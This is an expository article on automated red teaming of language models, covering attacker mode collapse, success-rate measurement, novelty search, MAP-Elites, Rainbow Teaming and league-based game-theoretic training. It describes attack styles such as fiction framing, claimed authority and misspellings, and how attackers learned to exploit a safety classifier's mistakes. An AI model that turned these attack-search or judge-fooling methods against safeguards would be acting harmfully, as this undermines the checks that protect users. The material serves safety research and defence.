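# Open-Ended Tournament Designs for Continually Discovering New AI Failure Modes

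## What it means to keep discovering failures

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before its users do. At first people did this by hand, writing prompts that might get a chatbot to produce an insult, a private phone number or instructions for a crime. Researchers now often give the job to a second language model, which can write hundreds of thousands of prompts in one run. A persistent weakness of these automated searches is that the attacking model tends to repeat an attack once it has found one that works.

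*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the output of a model trained to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot that never changes. Questions about stealing make up 54.7% of the output and questions about killing another 23.1%, which leaves less than a quarter for all other harms. This narrowing of an attacker's output to a few kinds of attack is called mode collapse. The percentages probably come from Ma and colleagues' own run, though they never say so. The table's caption cites a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and others, but the best-known collapse in that study had a different theme. Ma and colleagues trained an attacker of the same type as a baseline, and their appendix points to the table as an example of what a collapsed attacker produces.

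### Attacker, defender and judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) laid out the arrangement that later work has largely kept. An attacker writes an input, a defender (the model under test) answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge may be a model, a classifier or a few lines of code. The three form a loop when the judge's verdicts are used to train the attacker.

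The defender was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, and the judge was a smaller classifier trained to spot offensive language. Given only a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, the attacker wrote half a million of them, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then strengthened the attacker by showing it earlier successes as examples, fine-tuning it on those successes, and finally using reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing offensive replies. They tried three strengths of a penalty that kept the attacker close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

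| How the questions arose | Questions that drew an offensive reply | Share of three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Earlier successes as examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier successes | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
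| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty, the attacker did slightly better than paid human adversaries and lost only some variety. Variety then fell steeply as the penalty weakened. At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked well, and asked little else.

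Nothing in the reward prevents this. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used a common recent form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request and learns from how each compares with the group's average. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a training weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same weight whether they use four different tricks or one trick four times. Attacks that resembled an earlier success also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled an earlier failure, so the updates could raise the success rate by favoring attacks similar to earlier successes.

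*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured variety as the average distance between the sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of attacks on the same request. Against a frozen defender, this distance fell to 0.496 of its starting value after 12 attacker updates. When the defender trained too, it was still 0.891 at that point, but by update 24 the two figures were close, at 0.519 and 0.552. This comparison had only one run per condition, and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The evidence for the narrowing itself is stronger. Three co-training runs with different random seeds all ended between 0.61 and 0.63, while attack success kept rising. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also reports that attacks drifted towards a narrow set of framings.

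### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually score the loop by its attack success rate, a term with at least two meanings. It can be the fraction of attacks that caused a failure, according to the judge, or the fraction of goals (the harmful requests on the list) for which at least one attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how far apart the two can be. If each try at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − 0.99^*K*, which is 98% for 392 tries. One published method had 392 tries per request, and its developers compared the result with a rival's single try. The gap was smaller for Tava's untrained attacker, which succeeded with 4.3% of its attacks but with 23.1% of its goals when it had eight tries at each.

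The judge's mistakes distort both fractions. For single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

recorded rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where α is the real failure rate. Suppose the defender really fails on 1% of attacks, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but also flags 5% of harmless answers. The recorded rate is then about 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of the recorded failures are false alarms. An attacker trained on these verdicts will mostly learn how to fool the judge.

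### One failure, many attacks

Even with a perfect judge, neither fraction measures how many failure modes an attacker finds, where a failure mode is a kind of unwanted behaviour with a common cause. In an invented example, attacker A sends 2,000 attacks and 1,000 succeed. Of these, 700 work because the defender complies with requests framed as fiction, 250 because it complies with anyone who claims a professional role, and 50 because its safety training hardly covered one language. A's success rate is 50%, but it has found only three failure modes. Attacker B also sends 2,000 attacks and only 40 succeed, five for each of eight separate causes. B's success rate is 2%, but it has given the developers eight failure modes to fix.

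Software testers faced this problem earlier. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) pointed out that one fuzzer can produce more crashes than another while finding the same number of bugs or fewer. It also showed that the usual automatic rules for merging duplicate crashes were poor at grouping them by root cause. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) still has to separate crashes from bugs. It counts crashes with the same error type and stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the crash) as one, then checks the count on programs with known, planted bugs.

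When a language model insults someone, there is no stack trace to help find the cause. Perez and colleagues sorted about 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters by wording, then read the clusters to see what had gone wrong. In some, the chatbot had gone along with a question's objectionable premise. This method is good for learning what a large set of attacks contains, but it can't establish how many failure modes there are, because the researchers fixed the number of clusters in advance and questions with similar wording may or may not share a cause. Repair is perhaps the nearest substitute for a stack trace. If one narrow change to the defender stops two attacks, they probably exploited the same weakness, although retraining a model seldom makes so narrow a change.

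### From a loop to a tournament

Training an attacker against one frozen model amounts to one continuous contest. A tournament has repeated contests, with rules for scoring them and pairing players, and it keeps past players so that old opponents can return. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which teams built attackers and defenders, had three scored rounds. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes one of the attacking systems, which entered the first round with four attack strategies. By the second round it had seven, along with a planner that chose among them, and by the third it had another planner to choose the category of harm. The team attributes these changes to the defenders, which adapted to known attacks and so forced the attackers to keep innovating. Much of that innovation came from engineers who rebuilt their system between rounds, and the harder question is whether a program can innovate without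 them.

Ma and colleagues automated more of the process. Their system stores populations of attackers and defenders, and a game-solving program sets how often each new attacker faces each stored defender. Tava's co-training experiments use repeated, scored contests, but the attacker faces only the latest defender.

To keep discovering new failures, a system must keep producing candidates that differ from those it has already tried. Rewarding success alone does not produce such candidates.

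A tournament must also detect new kinds of failure, and whether it does depends heavily on the measure. In Tava's runs, the overlap of three-word sequences between attacks on the same request hardly changed during training, so a check based on that overlap would have raised no alarm. But the embedding distance fell by about half in two of the three runs, and against the frozen defender, 80% to 92% of the attacks came to start with the same four words. The judge also limits detection, because a classifier that returns only "success" or "failure" on a fixed list of requests cannot register that a success was of an unfamiliar kind.

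Finally, the system needs a memory. An attacker without a record of past finds will spend its effort rediscovering them. A defender that trains only against current attacks can lose its resistance to old ones, so failures that seemed fixed can return. Two ways to provide this memory are archives, which store varied past attacks, and leagues, which store past players.

### Three ways to stop

Discovery can end in mode collapse, cycling or exhaustion, and each needs a different remedy. In mode collapse, the attacker could still find other failures but has stopped looking for them. Tava's later updates fit this description. Between updates 19 and 24, attacks with the dominant opening succeeded 60% of the time against the frozen defender, and attacks with any other opening succeeded 47% of the time. The attacker was abandoning approaches that still often worked, though the data do not show whether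 those approaches exploited different weaknesses.

An attacker and defender can appear to make progress while cycling through the same failure modes. Suppose a defender learns to refuse harmful requests framed as fiction, so the attacker switches to claims of professional authority. The defender then trains against those and loses some of its resistance to fiction, so the attacker goes back to fiction. Each round produces new successes against the current defender, but the list of failure modes never grows beyond two. Game theorists call a contest non-transitive when beating an opponent does not imply beating everyone that opponent beats, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ma and colleagues argue that red teaming is non-transitive because the spread of payoffs in their system widened and then shrank during training, a pattern that earlier theory associates with non-transitive games. This evidence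 is indirect, since payoffs also spread out when some players are simply stronger than others, even without cycles.

Exhaustion means that the search has found everything its setup can express. The defender may still have other failures. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, searched for attacks to fill a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. After 2,000 steps against two Llama models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers. The search could still replace a prompt with a stronger one, but the grid had no cell for a 101st kind of attack. Tava's attacker had a less obvious limit. It wrote single messages of at most 300 tokens (word fragments), so it could never have found a failure that appears only late in a long conversation.

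An attack success rate can stay high whether the search has collapsed, is cycling, or has exhausted its setup. A discovery curve, which plots distinct confirmed failure modes against search effort, would go flat in all three cases, so telling them apart takes an intervention. If a fresh attacker soon finds something new, that suggests collapse. If long-retired attackers beat the current defender, the contest has probably been cycling. If neither kind of attacker helps, but longer conversations or a broader judge reveal new failures, the old setup was exhausted.

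There are four competing views on what to do about this. Advocates of archives hold that a search cannot converge on a single attack if it keeps a good example of every kind and builds new attacks from the stored ones. Advocates of leagues hold that a varied population of past and present opponents keeps any one exploit from working for long. Advocates of open-ended evolution hold that the challenges must change along with the players for a search to find failures that nobody listed at the start. Sceptics hold that any given attacker, defender and judge can find only a limited number of failures together, and that a more elaborate contest only exhausts them sooner.

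## The case for keeping an archive of varied attacks

Tava's attacker lost variety when it abandoned approaches that still succeeded almost half the time. Advocates of archives think that discarding attacks also makes stronger ones harder to find, because an odd attack that rarely works may be one change away from one that works very well. They therefore build new candidates from any attack in the archive, weak or strong.

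The argument comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve a design by making randomly changed copies, scoring them, and repeating the process with the better ones.

### When the objective misleads

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate the problem with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls both fingers outwards. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, so a search that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject the only move that leads out. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. The intermediate solutions that lead to the goal are its stepping stones.

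According to Woolley (2012), search by objective assumes that stepping stones look more and more like the goal, but often they do not. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) adds that nobody knows the stepping stones ahead of time. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by rewarding the right intermediate steps. The remaining option is to keep many different solutions in the hope that some turn out to be useful.

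Red teaming could present a deceptive problem. Suppose a defender refuses a harmful request written in a rare dialect, and refuses it when the user claims a professional role, but complies when an attack combines the two. Neither change raises the success rate by itself, so a search that keeps only improvements may never combine them.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to ignore the objective altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates. Its score is the mean distance to the *k* nearest past behaviours:

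ρ(x) = (1/*k*) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_*k*)]

Here μ₁ is the past behaviour most similar to x, μ₂ is the next most similar, and so on. The experimenter chooses *k* and the distance measure. If *k* is 3 and the nearest behaviours lie at distances 1, 2 and 6, the score is their average, 3. As more candidates land in the same area, the distances shrink, and so does the reward for going there. The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive, which a candidate enters if its score is above a threshold. Without the archive, the population could move to a new area and later drift back to the old one, which would be scored as if it were new.

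For a walking robot, the first new behaviours are different ways of falling over. Once the search has tried those, the robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while, so walking can emerge even though nothing rewards it.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots, each steered by a small neural network, that had to navigate mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, another rewarded them for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished, and a third selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

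| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the hard maze, goal-driven search worked no better than random selection. (The paper reports 3 successes for goal-driven search in one passage and 4 in a later one, but the conclusion is the same either way.) In the medium maze, novelty search and goal-driven search both always succeeded, but novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average and goal-driven search about 56,000.

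The last column matters more for red teaming. With two outer walls removed, robots could wander into empty space, where every final position was new but gave the search no information about mazes. Novelty search then did not do significantly better than goal-driven search. Language is also unbounded, since an attacker can write endless new prompts that have no effect on the defender. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) concludes that a search needs some push towards quality when its space is unbounded, or when the measure of diversity is unrelated to the behaviour the researcher wants.

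Lehman and Stanley also varied the descriptor, the features the search uses to tell behaviours apart. When they recorded only which of 16 squares a robot had finished in, novelty search still solved the hard maze, though it took about three times as long. It succeeded in 11 of 40 runs when they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal. The 16-square descriptor did limited harm because it merged only neighbouring positions. Distance from the goal merged positions on opposite sides of the maze, which hid the intermediate positions that led to the goal. The equivalent mistake in red teaming would be to describe attacks only by how harmful the reply was.

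### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are each effective and differ from one another. It makes solutions compete only with others of their own kind. The best-known algorithm of this type, and the one most often adapted for red teaming, is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out as follows:

1. Choose a performance score and a few features to serve as the descriptor. Divide each feature into bins, so that the bins form a grid.
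2. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two fall into the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its solution.
4. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 3.

The prompt held in a cell is called its elite. In an invented example, an archive has nine cells. Its rows are three kinds of harm (insults, leaks of private data and dangerous advice), its columns are three styles of attack (fiction, claimed authority and misspelling), and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 1. The archive starts with three random prompts. Two use fiction to elicit insults, so they belong in the same cell. They score 0.6 and 0.4, and the archive keeps only the first. The third claims authority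 to request private data and scores 0.2. Five updates follow.

| Update | Parent | Cell of the changed copy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insults, fiction (0.6) | Insults, fiction | 0.5 | Discarded, because the occupant has 0.6 |
| 2 | Private data, authority (0.2) | Private data, misspelling | 0.1 | Stored, because the cell was empty |
| 3 | Insults, fiction (0.6) | Private data, fiction | 0.7 | Stored, because the cell was empty |
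| 4 | Private data, misspelling (0.1) | Dangerous advice, misspelling | 0.8 | Stored, because the cell was empty |
| 5 | Dangerous advice, misspelling (0.8) | Private data, misspelling | 0.75 | Stored, replacing the prompt that had 0.1 |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Fiction | Authority | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.6 | empty | empty |
| Private data | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
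| Dangerous advice | empty | empty | 0.8 |

The strongest attack descends from a prompt that scored 0.1, which came from one that scored 0.2. A search that kept only its best prompt would have started from the one that scored 0.6 and discarded both ancestors. In update 5, the improvement returned to the cell it had come from.

Researchers usually summarise an archive like this with two numbers, which *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines for attacks on language models. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a prompt, here 5 of 9, or 56%. The QD-score is the sum of the stored scores, here 3.05.

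Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary search on a task in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites filled more cells and also found a better top network, even though the conventional search selected only for performance. Most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the grid, but the full lineages of the four elites that Mouret and Clune traced often ran through many different regions, as the stepping-stone argument predicts. They called these data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

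*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists several other tasks, including soft robot design, in which quality-diversity search found a better single solution than methods that looked only for the best one. This may be because good solutions of different kinds tend to have much in common, as Mouret (2018) argues in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. A good solution in one cell is then a promising start for another. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the same argument to coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps every agent it produces because an old one may lead to an improvement long after its discovery.

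*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) challenges the need for an archive by proposing to solve deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity. Mazes and small networks also differ greatly from chatbots, so the case for archives in red teaming has to rest on evidence from attacks on language models.

### Rainbow Teaming

The main evidence of that kind is Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system by Samvelyan and colleagues. Its ten-by-ten grid pairs risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, with attack styles, such as role play, slang, misspellings and emotional manipulation. Each cell holds one prompt. To start the search, the attacker writes prompts for the risk categories from scratch and rewrites them in the different styles. Each iteration then has four steps.

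The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive, with every stored prompt equally likely. It also picks the cell that the new prompt should fill, strongly favouring cells whose current prompt works badly. With the published settings, a cell whose prompt scores 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to be picked as one whose prompt scores 0.9.

In Rainbow Teaming's mutation step, the attacker, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the parent prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. Ordinary MAP-Elites makes a random change and then checks which cell the result belongs in. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, which avoids the errors of an automatic classifier and keeps the attacker from neglecting whole categories. However, a prompt's label records only the category and style the attacker was told to use, and no step of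 the search checks that the prompt fits them.

The program discards a new prompt that shares too many word sequences with its parent. The chosen threshold removes about 24% of the new prompts.

The defender answers the new prompt. A judge, again Llama 2 70B, compares this answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced and decides which is more harmful. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, the judge makes the comparison several times, swapping the order, and the majority decides. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the current one in the cell.

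Samvelyan and colleagues compared answers instead of scoring them for two reasons. Earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, nothing can replace that prompt. To test their choice, they ran a version that kept prompts based on scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. That version did better when evaluated with Llama Guard but worse when evaluated with GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. It also almost stopped updating the archive once the scores had reached their maximum, while the version with comparisons kept updating it. Continued updates don't necessarily mean progress, though, because a judge that sometimes picks the less harmful answer would also keep replacing prompts.

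### How well the attacks worked

After 2,000 iterations, the success rate was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 judging what was unsafe. It was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. These results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones.

The percentages describe the 100 prompts that survived the search. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a full run generated at least 32,000 candidates. The success rate per attempt must have been far lower at the start, but Samvelyan and colleagues do not report it.

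They also checked their two automated evaluators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, against four of the paper's own authors, who labelled 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Two people agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, while GPT-4 agreed with people on 81% and Llama Guard on 78%. But people called 70% of the answers unsafe and GPT-4 called 66% unsafe, so they would agree on about 56% even if they had labelled at random in those proportions. The check did not cover the comparing judge that steered the search.

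Measured success also depends heavily on the choice of judge. Samvelyan and colleagues adapted Rainbow Teaming to JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful requests, and generated 1,000 prompts. Llama Guard counted 66 successes across 41 requests, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 across 7. Under either judge, Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps refining its attack on one request. With the same attacking model and 2,000 prompts, PAIR had 14 successes according to Llama Guard and one according to the benchmark's classifier. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems more reliable than their success rates. In a further experiment on help with cyberattacks, also described in Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), the automatic judge marked every stored prompt as a success against all four defenders, while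 human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

Many of the prompts worked on models other than the one they were made for. On average, their success rate on another model was about half of their rate on the original defender. The direction made a large difference:

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
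| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

The table counts a prompt as successful if Llama Guard flagged at least one of four answers. Attacks developed against the better-defended Llama models carried over fairly well, but those developed against Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2. A search against a weak defender can therefore fill its grid with prompts that don't work against a stronger one.

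### Did the archive itself help?

A capable attacker might have reached as high a success rate without the stepping stones. Samvelyan and colleagues ran two reduced versions of the system against Llama 2-chat 7B. In one, the attacker wrote every candidate without seeing a parent prompt. In the other, it saw a parent but could only rewrite it for the same cell, so no idea could move between cells. The full system ended with a higher success rate than either, which suggests that both the stored prompts and the movement between cells contributed.

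They published those comparisons only as curves, but numbers are available for a similar test on trivia questions. The system looked for questions that a small model would get wrong, on a grid of topic, length and question word. Samvelyan reports that the full version filled 97% of the cells with an average score of 0.91, while a version that wrote questions from scratch, without building on earlier ones, filled 90% and averaged 0.79. The full version's archive also held more varied questions. Drawing on the archive therefore helped moderately on a task where writing questions from scratch already worked quite well.

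This supports reusing earlier finds, but it is weaker support for the original argument, in which a poor and peculiar solution leads to a strong one. Samvelyan and colleagues expected, more simply, that a prompt that works for one kind of crime will often work for another after small changes. Neither comparison separates the two explanations. That would require tracing the ancestors of the strongest prompts to see how many had scored badly, as in update 4 of the invented example.

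If one trick works everywhere, as the simpler explanation suggests, the quickest way to fill the grid is to copy that trick into every cell and change only the topic. Roughly this happened when Samvelyan switched off the similarity filter. The attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts repeated much more of each other's text. As a result, a standard compression program shrank the archive by a factor of 6.4, compared with 3.1 when the filter was on. The grid alone did not prevent mode collapse in wording. The filter did much to prevent it, but it compares a prompt only with its parent.

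### Retraining the defender

Developers want varied attacks so that they can fix the weaknesses the attacks reveal. Samvelyan tested this with 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, which held 1,500 prompts. Samvelyan used twelve archives as training data, with safe refusals written by a larger Llama 2 model as the target answers, and kept the other three, which held 300 prompts, for testing.

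| Attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, judged by GPT-4 | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 300 stored prompts kept out of the training data | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search of 2,000 iterations | 92% | 39% |

The training barely reduced the model's general ability. Its score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on a test of school mathematics and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a broad knowledge test. PAIR, which played no part in the training, succeeded on 14% of the JailbreakBench requests beforehand and on none afterwards, so the training also protected against attacks other than Rainbow Teaming's own prompts. According to Samvelyan, Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

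The 0.3% figure comes from 300 test prompts that shared a grid, an attacker and an original defender with the training data, so it mostly measured whether the model had learned to refuse attacks like those it had seen. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, and it found a working prompt for 39 of the 100 cells. A developer who looked only at the stored prompts would have concluded that the problem was almost gone.

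Those 39 prompts may have exploited weaknesses that the first search missed, or they may have reached the old weaknesses through new wording. The experiment did not distinguish between the two. Samvelyan expected further rounds of attack and retraining to make the model even more robust, but reported only this one.

### What a full grid counts

A filled grid shows that a search has covered the grid's categories, but not that it is still making discoveries. Samvelyan and colleagues call their search open-ended partly because it kept replacing prompts after the archive had filled with successful ones, but each new prompt had the same labels as the one it replaced.

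Counting filled cells can overstate the number of failure modes. If a defender is vulnerable to role play on every topic, attacks exploiting that one weakness can fill all ten role-play cells. Counting can also understate the number, because each cell keeps only one prompt. If two unrelated weaknesses produce attacks with the same labels, the archive keeps only the stronger attack and loses the evidence of the other weakness.

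A grid can also stop filling long before it is full. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran MAP-Elites on a 216-cell grid against newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The archive stopped growing at around generation 20 of 30, with 36 cells occupied. The study was small and its judge mostly looked for typical refusal phrases, so it is weak evidence of how safe the models were. The plateau still illustrates a problem that Mouret and Clune pointed out in 2015. A cell may stay empty because no solution exists for it or because the search failed to find one, and the archive looks the same in both cases.

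Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation of their system. They suggest adding categories, keeping several prompts in each cell, or having the program find the categories automatically. Some later systems have no grid. The one in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

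## The case for a league of rivals

Rainbow Teaming searched for attacks on a fixed defender, and after Samvelyan retrained that defender, a second search still found attacks that worked. Advocates of leagues want a system that keeps repeating that second search automatically. They argue that a capable attacker has to learn to beat a fixed opponent only once, whereas a population of opponents that keep learning will keep presenting new problems.

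Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, complain that researchers usually train agents to beat a fixed set of opponents and neglect the task of generating new opponents that behave in unfamiliar ways. They also explain why a fixed opponent soon stops being a useful teacher. In the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, the chance that one player beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings:

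P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (rating of v − rating of w)))

Here α is a positive constant. If α is 1, a learner that moves from one point ahead to two points ahead raises its win rate from 73% to 88%. Moving from five points ahead to six raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the learner can no longer learn much from the results about how to improve. Self-play, in which a model trains against itself, avoids this because the opponent improves at the same pace.

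### Cycling and fictitious self-play

Self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the company's StarCraft system, uses rock-paper-scissors to show what happens when this is false. An agent that mostly plays rock trains against itself and switches to paper, which beats rock. The next version switches to scissors and the one after that returns to rock, so the agent has made no progress even though each version beat the one before it.

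Most games mix progress with cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues studied symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that any such game is the sum of a transitive part, in which ratings alone decide the result, and a cyclic part, in which a player's gains against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others.

Fictitious self-play reduces cycling by training each new version against all earlier versions, weighted equally. The new version is a best response to that mixture, meaning the strategy that scores highest against it. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the history contains one rock and one paper. Against this history, rock averages −0.5, scissors 0 and paper 0.5. The next version therefore plays paper again, while ordinary self-play would have moved on to scissors. Play still cycles through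 the three moves, but each run of the same move tends to last longer, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the history approach one-third each. This even mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can do better by changing strategy.

### Policy-space response oracles

Equal weights waste games on opponents that the learner already beats. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which the system works out how much weight each past strategy deserves:

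1. Play the strategies in the population against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents, for instance the Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the current population.
3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture. The training procedure is the "oracle" of the name.
4. Add the new strategy to the population and go back to step 1.

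If step 2 puts all the weight on the newest stored strategy, the method becomes iterated best response, which can cycle as self-play can. It becomes fictitious play if the weights are equal, and double oracle if they come from the Nash equilibrium. Double oracle is an older algorithm that is easy to run by hand on rock-paper-scissors. In the example below, the population starts with only rock.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of that population | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Result |
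|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | All rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Add paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | All paper | −1 | 0 | 1 | Add scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One-third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

In round 2, rock gets no weight because paper beats it, but it stays in the population. If the system had deleted rock then, round 3 would have started with only paper and scissors. Their equilibrium is all scissors, so the best response would have been rock, and the system would have spent the round rediscovering a strategy it had already found.

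After round 3, no move scores above zero against the mixture, so there is nothing left to add. Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games, though in the worst case, as here, it has to go through every strategy first. This guarantee is useful for finding an unbeatable player, but it also means that a closed game with finitely many strategies stops producing new discoveries at equilibrium.

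PSRO can even stop before it has found everything worth finding. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if players can force a tie, the equilibrium is trivial to find, although the game may still contain rich strategies. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "pass", that always tied, a population containing only "pass" would already be at equilibrium, and PSRO would stop without discovering rock, paper or scissors. In red teaming, a defender can do something similar by refusing every request. It never gives a harmful answer, so no attacker can score against it and the search finds nothing. A tournament therefore has to penalise defenders for refusing harmless requests.

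*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a related conflict between being hard to beat and exploiting others. Hennes, Li and colleagues replaced the usual oracle with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote each new strategy as a program. One test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, where random play is unbeatable but never takes advantage of a predictable opponent. They measured the final mixtures of strategies against 43 programs, most of which had an exploitable pattern.

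| How PSRO trained new strategies | Average score per match | Worst average loss to any one program |
|---|---|---|
| Language model revises its code after losing | 160 | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve, a larger evolutionary search over code | 51 | 25 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst-case loss, although its five runs varied too much to separate it clearly from the simpler language-model method. It also exploited the 43 programs much less. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents lose their weight in the equilibrium mixture, so the oracle concentrates on withstanding strong ones. A red team wants the opposite, since its job is to find and exploit weaknesses. The last row also matters because, if the oracle is a poor learner, PSRO can stop when training fails to find a better response, and from the outside this looks the same as a true equilibrium.

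Balduzzi and colleagues designed a version of PSRO that can keep going after it finds the equilibrium. It trains each useful strategy only against the opponents that strategy already beats or ties, to make it more specialised. On two games about dividing limited resources, this produced stronger populations than self-play or the standard versions of PSRO. They warn that if every agent has its own narrow weakness, the method will produce a large population of specialists. This is a fault in a game-playing system but might be useful to a red team.

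### Why middling players need many rivals

The population size a league needs depends on how many strategies beat one another in cycles at the players' level of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies in such cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because many styles of play each beat some rivals and lose to others. The top is narrow again because the best players have few weaknesses that a particular style can exploit.

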